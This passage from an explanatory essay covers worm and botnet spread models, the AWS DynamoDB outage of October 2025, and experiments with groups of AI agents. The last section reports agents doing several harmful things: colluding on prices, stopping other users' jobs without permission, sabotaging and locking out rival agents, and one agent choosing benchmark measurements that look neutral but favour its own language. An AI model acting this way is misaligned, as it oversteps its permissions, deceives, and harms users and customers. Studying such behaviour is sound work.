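In this equation for logistic growth, *I* is the number of infected machines, *N* is the number that the worm can infect, and *b* is the rate at which each infected machine infects others at the start. The part in brackets is the share of vulnerable machines that are still clean. At first this share is close to 1, and infections double every 0.69/*b* seconds if *b* is measured per second. Growth slows as more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

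The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected at least 75,000 machines running Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, so *b* was about 0.08. Starting from one machine, the equation gives about 130 infections after one minute, 14,000 after two and nearly 73,000 after three. The real worm slowed after about three minutes because its traffic had clogged the networks, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Code Red, a worm that had seemed fast in 2001, took about 37 minutes to double.

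Slammer's traffic was unusually easy to recognise, and many sites began to block it within an hour. This quick response relieved the networks, but almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slammer carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle.

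Microsoft had published a fix before the outbreak, but many owners had not installed it. Installing it would have reduced *N* and also *b*, because a worm that picks addresses at random hits vulnerable machines less often when there are fewer of them. If owners had installed the fix on nine in ten of the vulnerable machines, the doubling time would have risen to about 85 seconds. By the same equation, the worm would then have infected half of the remaining 7,500 in about 18 minutes, still less time than many sites took to respond.

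### Mirai and its rivals

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had the manufacturer's default password. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it from August 2016 to February 2017, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its attempts to spread. It infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, initially doubling every 75 minutes. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of September, briefly reached 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February.

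These were some of the least powerful devices on the internet, but together they could overwhelm well-defended sites. In September they flooded security journalist Brian Krebs's website with over 600 gigabits of data a second, in one of the largest attacks recorded at the time.

On 30 September the code appeared on a public forum, and other people began building their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that had no infrastructure in common, which suggests many separate operators. By mid-October two newer botnets had overtaken the original, and one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The versions competed for the same devices, and a copy that took over a device shut down any rivals it found there. Unlike most of the reverts on Wikipedia, this was a real conflict between programs, but the devices stayed infected whichever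 version won.

Once Mirai's code was public, its makers could shut down their own botnet but not anyone else's. They were later arrested and pleaded guilty, according to Avast's *Hacker creates seven new variants of the Mirai botnet*, yet new variants kept appearing. Liu and Wang (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples in *Tracking Mirai variants*. In July 2026, almost ten years after the code's release, the FBI and Google took down a network called NetNut. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, links NetNut and a botnet called Popa to infections with Mirai variants.

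The growth equation helps to explain why the arrests changed so little. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but the device can catch it again. If owners restart infected devices at a rate *r*, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *bI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *rI*

and the number of infections settles at *N*(1 − *r*/*b*), provided that *r* is smaller than *b*. Mirai's early doubling time gives a *b* of about 0.55 an hour. Even if every owner restarted their device once a day, more than 90% of vulnerable devices would be infected at any moment. The real botnet did not keep up its early pace, so this is only an illustration, but nothing in the equation depends on whether the maker is free or in prison. An arrest prevents the attacks that person would have ordered. To reduce the infection itself, someone has to fix the devices, block the worm's traffic or clean machines faster than they catch it.

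Some network operators seem to have done this. The number of infected devices on Telefónica's network in Colombia fell by 98.5% between September and February, and Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the company may have acted against Mirai. Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers soon after a Mirai variant caused an outage in November.

### Conficker without its author

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread to millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had published a fix four weeks earlier. Each day, infected computers checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet names formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked these addresses before the worm's author could use them. Shortly before, the security company FireEye had tried something similar against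 a botnet called Srizbi, but after about two weeks FireEye could not afford to continue, and the criminals regained control.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the group's members, describes how the worm's author next released a version that, from 1 April 2009, would look for updates at addresses chosen from a daily list of 50,000. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block the addresses, and it largely succeeded. However, infected computers could now also pass updates directly to one another, and nearly a million had already switched to the new version. In April some of them received software designed to frighten people into paying for fake virus protection.

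Nearly everyone interviewed thought the group had kept the author from taking control of the botnet, but the April update shows that it only partly succeeded. It is also hard to say what the group prevented, because nobody had publicly identified the author or established what the botnet was for. Some researchers thought the publicity had scared the author off, and a few suspected that the botnet was a diversion.

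The group saw its failure to clean infected computers as its biggest failure. A year after the worm's release, between five and thirteen million computers still had one of the two early versions. The group could not send these computers a command to delete the worm, because the author had used encryption to block commands from anyone else. The author was best placed to recall the worm, but the group had made that harder by blocking the addresses. The remaining option was to clean the computers one by one. Many ran pirated copies of Windows, whose users were less likely to install updates.

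*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker six years after the outbreak, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no evidence that these had any effect on Conficker. Other factors, such as the use of unlicensed software, explained much more of the variation between countries. Some internet providers may have decided that an abandoned botnet wasn't worth the trouble. But an infected machine is often open to other attacks, and about 284,000 of the machines also had software from another botnet, GameOver Zeus, according to The Register (2015). The security company Trend Micro still counted more than 2.5 million Conficker infections during 2017, CyberScoop reported in *Conficker worm still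 spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*.

### Botnets and takedowns up to 2026

Police and security companies have since become better at taking command away from operators. On 31 August 2026 they disrupted Sality, a botnet that had been active since at least 2003. Its infected computers passed messages directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. According to *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026), this let it survive earlier attempts to disrupt it. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike and its partners used the same design to cut more than 15,000 computers off from the suspected Russian operators.

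The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) gives much larger figures for Sality, with a peak of up to one million machines and more than 11 million associated internet addresses. The address count is a poor guide to size because a machine's address can change many times. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses, although they estimated that no more than about 600,000 devices were infected at once. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the longer job of finding Sality's victims and cleaning their machines began after the takedown.

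Badbox is much larger than what remained of Sality. The German government seized Badbox's control servers in December 2024, but by March 2025 researchers had described a second operation, Badbox 2.0. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation has since redirected the traffic of nearly 3 million devices to its own servers, according to Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. This keeps criminals from using the devices but does not remove the malicious software, so most of them may be in much the same state as the computers Conficker's author abandoned.

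Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious software, counted 14,952 botnet control servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. That drop only returned the number to about its early 2024 level, and the count excludes botnets that don't need control servers, such as Sality. On 12 November 2026, police announced that they had seized 235 servers and 257 web domains used by three families of criminal software, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026).

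A botnet may survive an order to shut down. In late 2023, the devices in the Mozi botnet received an update meant to dismantle it, and many observers thought it was gone. More than two years later, some devices were still exchanging messages and spreading the program, although nobody was maintaining it any more.

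## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Most of the programs in the earlier cases had separate owners who could not inspect one another's code. By contrast, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and software over the internet, wrote and ran all the programs behind its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, and its engineers could examine every part. The outage began in one of AWS's groups of data centres, in northern Virginia, and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Snapchat, Roblox, Reddit, Venmo and other services failed, and there were over 17 million outage reports, according to Gremlin's *Reliability lessons from the 2025 AWS DynamoDB outage*.

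### Why a database needs programs to update its addresses

The outage started in DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical address of a machine. Without an address, the program can't connect, even if the database is working.

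DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and each passes incoming requests on to hundreds of servers. The DNS records have to change when AWS adds machines, hardware fails, or one location gets too busy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) puts the number of these records at hundreds of thousands, too many for people to keep up to date by hand.

AWS divided the work between a program called the Planner and three copies of another called the Enactor. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactors copy the plans into Route 53, AWS's DNS service. One Enactor could do this alone, but AWS runs three in different locations so that updates continue if one fails.

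Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcript of a talk by the DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard, explains how the Enactors take turns. Before an Enactor changes the records for one of DynamoDB's names, it must get a lock. If another Enactor holds the lock, the first one waits and tries again. The design was supposed to be safe without locks, but engineers find simultaneous changes hard to reason about.

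### How the clean-up deleted the live addresses

In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which programs happen to act. This one went as follows, with plan numbers based on Howard's illustration:

1. An Enactor started work on plan 110 and checked that it was newer than the plan in use, which it was. The Enactor then failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. A second Enactor picked up plan 145 and quickly applied it to all of DynamoDB's names.
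3. The delayed Enactor finally got the lock and wrote plan 110 over plan 145. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start.
4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted plan 110, and with it every address for DynamoDB's main name in the region.

Programs that looked up DynamoDB now got a valid reply containing no addresses. The next plan should have repaired this soon. But with each update, an Enactor also saved a pointer to the previous plan so engineers could return to it quickly. The previous plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle that. The update and the saving of the pointer had to succeed together or not at all, so every further update failed.

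All the programs ran as they were coded to. Briefly restoring an old plan would have done little harm without the clean-up, and the clean-up would have been harmless if plan 110 had not been in use. A test of a single Enactor could not have produced this sequence. The code relied on an outdated check and failed when the previous plan was missing, but these defects mattered only when events happened in this unlikely order.

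Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the outage: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. Engineers had added all five to make the system more reliable.

### From one database to everything else

The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the records by 2:25. One team alone had received hundreds of alarms, and it took fifteen minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The plans had long random codes for names, which tired people found hard to compare. Many of the repair tools also relied on the Enactors, which had broken. Customers could reconnect only as their computers discarded the stored empty replies, which took until 2:40.

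The database was then working again, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, did not fully recover until 1:50 p.m. An EC2 management program checks each physical server every few minutes to renew what AWS calls a lease. A server without a lease can't start new virtual computers, but those already running on it continue. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since before midnight.

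When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew the leases across the region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says that engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. After trying several remedies, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of the machines that ran the management program, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease.

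New virtual computers could now start, but many had no network connection because another program had a large backlog of network settings to distribute, which it didn't clear until 10:36. A system that checks the health of load balancers was testing these unconnected machines. Its results alternated between failure and success, so it kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back. This activity overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic switch that took still more working equipment out of service. Engineers turned off the switch at 9:36.

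Some safeguards failed in smaller ways. AWS's support site switched to another region, as designed, and was meant to bypass an account-checking program if that program failed to respond. The program instead returned invalid data, which didn't trigger the bypass, so customers couldn't open or view support cases for almost three hours.

### When overload outlasts its cause

The collapse in EC2 fits a pattern that Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a surge in requests, overloads a system, and the overload creates extra work that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. This work often comes from retries, in which a program sends a request again after getting no answer.

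Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a simple case. A server can answer 10 requests a second, and its clients normally send 5. A client gives up on an answer after 5 seconds and retries up to five times. If every attempt fails, each request turns into six, and the server receives

5 × (1 + 5) = 30 requests a second,

which is three times its capacity, even though real demand is only half of it.

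The simulated server had room for a queue of 150 requests and answered 10 a second. Clients sent 15 a second for ten minutes, which filled the queue. A request at the back then waited 15 seconds, but its client gave up after 5. The server was answering requests that clients had already abandoned, and their retries kept the queue full even after the clients had gone back to 5 requests a second. With a queue of only 35, the server turned away more requests during the surge, but the longest wait was 3.5 seconds, so answers arrived in time and the server recovered.

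More generally, a server with capacity *C*, normal load *L* and *r* retries per failed request can get stuck only if *L* × (1 + *r*) is greater than *C*. In the example, reducing the load below about 1.7 requests a second would therefore always clear the queue. A much smaller reduction may be enough if the wait is only slightly too long. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with a capacity of 10, a load of 9.5 and three retries. Its queue was still full ten minutes after a surge had ended, but reducing the load to 8 cleared it quickly.

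EC2's management program was renewing leases rather than answering clients, but its work also expired before it was finished and went back into the queue. Engineers broke the loop by limiting new work and emptying the queues. But the loop explains only the first few hours of the delay. After 5:28, the backlog of network settings and the request limits themselves caused most of the delay, and engineers did not start to relax the limits until 11:23.

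Retrying and queueing are sensible on their own. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the faults behind such failures "sins of composition", because each part's way of stabilising itself destabilises another. In their model of a retry storm, the server recovers if it answers new requests before retries, or if clients wait longer before each new attempt. In an experiment described in *RetryGuard* (2025), AWS's default retry settings led to a milder retry storm involving DynamoDB and Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' code. DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to settle.

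This type of failure was well known before October 2025, although the outage's date and trigger were hard to predict. Bronson and colleagues considered such failures "much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict". Huang (2022) reported that a search of more than 600 public incident reports identified 21 metastable failures, most commonly lasting four to ten hours. Retries helped sustain over half of them. DynamoDB itself had failed in the same region in September 2015, when a brief network disruption left an internal service overloaded, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Details DynamoDB Outage, Preventive Measures* (2015). Brooker (2021), an Amazon engineer, thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new the idea was, since people who study control systems and health care had long known of similar problems.

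### What Amazon switched off and changed

By 5:38 a.m. on 20 October, AWS had disabled the Planner and the Enactors in every region, although only Virginia had failed. Engineers knew by then that there was a race condition but not exactly how it worked, and it could have occurred in any region. With the programs off, the existing addresses stayed in place. AWS could no longer add capacity automatically, but Howard said this was acceptable because DynamoDB's capacity is planned weeks or months ahead. AWS had built the system so that it could be turned off safely, unlike Morris's worm, which could not receive commands.

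Engineers had fixed the race condition by 22 October, and the corrected programs were running everywhere by 28 October. AWS also announced a limit on how much equipment a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, new tests of lease recovery, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length.

A longer project, which began before the outage, divides DynamoDB into separate units, each with its own DNS management, so one bad update can't take down a whole region. Howard also noted that most new plans came from routine changes that could have waited hours, and that with fewer plans the race would never have appeared. AWS could send routine changes through a slower channel and keep a fast one for emergencies. But engineers would then rarely use the emergency channel, and might discover it was broken only when they needed it.

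### Could formal verification have caught it?

Race conditions are a familiar kind of bug, so one could argue that AWS should have found this one with formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system always obeys a stated rule. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding such bugs because, according to Howard, a test might run a million times without producing the sequence of events that causes the failure.

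A model checker works through all the possible orders of events in a simplified description of a system. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) described one Planner and two Enactors and used a checker to test the rule that no program may delete the plan in use. The checker found a sequence of events that broke the rule and was very similar to the real one. When he made the Enactor's steps indivisible, so that no other program could act between them, the problem disappeared.

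Younas acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight. In an early version of the model in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), an Enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in a single step, and the checker found nothing wrong. The race appeared only when the modeller split the work into three steps. Someone who didn't already suspect a problem there might well have kept the simpler version.

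AWS had formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but not of the part that failed. When engineers built one after the outage, they found that the original design was correct and that the code had gradually departed from it. The system would therefore have passed a check at the design stage. With the help of Amazon Q, an AI assistant, the engineers compared the model with the code that had been running that day. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race condition. To catch a fault like this in advance, engineers would have to repeat the comparison whenever the code changes.

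The overload in EC2 is harder to rule out through verification, because a system can collapse in this way without any error in its logic. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues at Amazon wrote in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014) that they could find logical errors with formal methods but not "sustained emergent performance degradation" caused by feedback loops.

Alvaro and colleagues model a server by the number of requests in its queue and the number waiting to be retried, and calculate how likely each is to rise or fall. Engineers can use the model to see which settings might leave the server stuck, and roughly how long it would take to recover. Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, had presented the approach in May 2025, five months before the outage. They had simulated no more than three dependent services at once, and warned that such predictions have little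 practical value until tests on the real system confirm them.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead prove that a system will recover from every shock of a specified kind, even if nobody knows which fault the shock would expose. After an incident at a large gaming platform, they redesigned the program that manages its servers and proved that the new version recovers in this way. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of shock.

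## Groups of AI agents in experiments and in use

After its outage, AWS could compare its programs' code with a formal description of what they were supposed to do. Nobody can do that for an AI agent, a program in which a large language model makes the decisions. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or booking a table, and the agent works out the steps. Even someone who has tested the agent on a thousand requests can't be sure what it will do with the next one.

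AI agents can also write to one another to ask for help, bargain or mislead, whereas the trading programs of 2010 affected one another only through their orders. Agents that work for different people often run on the same model, much as two of Wikipedia's redirect bots ran on the same code.

### Many agents, one choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of the company's Claude models. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Programmers who share a project usually make their changes in a separate copy, called a branch, with its own name, but 18 of the agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

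Identical behaviour can do more harm than a duplicate name when agents share something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. An agent could improve its chances by sending requests more often, so the agents soon set up programs that sent them 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000. The web crawlers overloaded sites in a similar way, but people had chosen how often those programs would visit.

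Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, measured how much work groups lose to this kind of crowding. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A turned away then moved to the idle B. B took two, and the other eight went back to A. All 12 groups followed this same sequence. Agents that couldn't see the numbers mostly tried A again, and their groups finished sooner.

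In a further test, A had failed and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down. Nine agents still had jobs to run, and each learned that someone had just used A successfully. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs finished is

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would therefore finish eight jobs. But in all 24 runs in which agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 also knew how A might recover, all nine chose A, so only six jobs finished and B went unused. Any one agent would have done better at B, where it was certain to succeed, than at A, where its chance was six in nine. However, the nine agents had identical instructions and information, so reasoning that led one of them to choose B might well have led them all to choose it.

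Some randomness would have helped. If each agent had independently gone to B with a probability of one in four, the group would have finished about 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues achieved something similar by giving each agent a number without telling it what the number was for. With two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agents spread out more and finished more jobs when they had different numbers than when they all had the same one.

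### When every agent is wrong at once

Correlated failure, which the Bank of England's committee feared among trading models, is easy to underestimate. If *n* agents do the same task and each independently makes a mistake with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are wrong is *p*ⁿ. For ten agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, this is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a misleading web page or a gap in the model's training, makes all of them fail with probability *c*. The rest of the time, each fails independently with probability *q*. Then

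chance that one given agent fails = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*

chance that all *n* fail = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ

If *c* is 1% and *q* is about 4%, each agent still fails 5% of the time, so testing a single agent gives the same result as before. But the chance that all ten fail is about 1%, roughly a hundred billion times higher than before. Adding more agents would hardly reduce this chance, because it can't fall below *c*.

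The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and the chance of at least one failure is slightly lower with the shared cause, 34% instead of 40%. Someone who owns one agent therefore has little reason to care about the difference, but it matters to people who depend on all ten or use some of them to check the others.

Language models' mistakes are strongly correlated. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the mistakes were independent, that many shared failures would require the average model to get at least 89% of the questions wrong, which is hardly better than guessing among the ten possible answers. The failures overlap partly because some questions are much harder than others. But the models also tended to choose the same wrong answer, which difficulty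 alone doesn't explain, although a mistake in the answer key could.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models in pairs and found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A firm that buys agents from several developers may therefore get less protection against shared mistakes than it expects.

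### Groups that settle on one answer

Agents that start with different choices can also come to agree. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five turns, and its instructions don't mention that it belongs to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

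Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no preference. In a version with only Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third turn they chose it 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. Agents that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M without a match returned to Q in only 45%. As the game went on, M became the more familiar and therefore safer choice, a bias that testing one agent on its first turn would not have revealed.

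Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

In a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that a group can reverse its members' preference. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents running on four models had nearly the same tendencies, but groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

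Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words, and around 10,000 for another. A test with 20 agents may therefore give a different result from a deployment of 20,000, even with the same model and instructions.

How large can a group get and still agree? De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested groups of up to 1,000. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options. The researchers repeatedly pick an agent at random, show it everyone else's current choice and ask it to choose again. If *m* is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, the chance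 that the agent picks the first is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½ × [tanh(*βm*) + 1].

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and the number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, so *m* is 0.2. With a *β* of 0, the next agent is equally likely to choose either option. With a *β* of 2, it joins the majority 69% of the time, and with a *β* of 3.75, 82% of the time. Each agent that joins enlarges the majority and makes the next agent more likely to join, creating a feedback loop.

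For most models, *β* falls as the group grows. Full agreement becomes practically unreachable once *β* drops below about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 3.5 for 1,000 agents. The largest group that could still reach full agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

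All these models are now old, and the researchers timed only one GPT-4 Turbo group of 1,000. The task was also very simple. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no memory, no reward and no right answer to find. De Marzo told Öz that the results don't show that agents "can already work together on complex tasks".

#### Facts that only one member knows

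Following the majority is riskier when there is a right answer. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and all the facts together favoured the better one. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose the better option. Across 400 runs per model, a majority of the group voted for the better option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36% of the time with the other models, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

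People often fail the same test because they spend the discussion on what everyone already knows. But a company that replaces a committee with four agents may assume that the agents will give it four separate opinions.

#### Prices again

Sellers who agree on a price may profit at their customers' expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Agents without the channel matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

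The matching prices are much weaker evidence of collusion than the private messages. Competition between identical sellers also leads to a single price, and Anthropic gives no figures for how far these prices were above cost. Competition authorities look for such messages and could not find them when pricing programs learned separately.

### A danger that is nobody's job

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents often caught fewer mistakes than one agent working alone. In the main experiment, one manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

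No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to favour lives over money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them while discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

With Claude Mythos Preview, programs built by teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model that does well in a team on one task may therefore do badly on another.

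Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. In the sepsis task, each programmer agent worked on its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered less often that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix it. Users usually want an agent to keep to its assigned task, but here no agent was assigned to check the whole program.

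The researchers tested this explanation by comparing runs statistically. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because another Claude model had judged from the transcripts what each agent did, and the explanation held up less well in the news task.

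Stronger evidence comes from changing the teams. When the manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and let that programmer change any part of it, the share of cases caught rose by 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification for everyone brought the gain to 32 points. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

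### One agent for each person

Srinivasan's teams had common goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent a different user and compared the group with a single agent that served everyone. Its 77 scenarios had four settings: researchers with a shared computing budget, programmers who all want their code merged before a release, urgent patients who need appointments at a fully booked clinic, and people who share a food order or a booking.

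The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could communicate. The figures for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
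|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the group did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four users to sixteen. With the shared orders, the special request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before the message arrived. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Much of this failure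 therefore came from how messages were delivered, which a better model might not have fixed.

Groups of agents can still get good results. In the clinic, agents received new instructions to find urgent patients a place the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 groups then succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent.

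A better result for the group can be worse for some of its members. In the computing setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score measured the total value of the completed work, so a run could score well even when some users' jobs were stopped or shrunk.

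### Agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when users' instructions contradict one another, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had information about the others. The researchers ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

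With every model, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or had not ended when time ran out. Newer models usually did better, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, undid the damage and asked a person to decide.

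Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, and such a run still counts as a truce if they later reversed the lockout. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can also use force more quickly. Someone who checked on the project after one hour might have found two of the three agents locked out, even though it was peaceful after four.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents arranged among themselves to choose a programming language by testing which gave the fastest program, which may be a sensible way to choose. The agent assigned to Rust reasoned about which measurements would look neutral but still favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set, so those two users would not get what they had asked for.

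### Outside the laboratory

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or a fixed number of turns, and most used the same model for every agent in a group. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Long experiments also require a lot of computation. Running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once with a group of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

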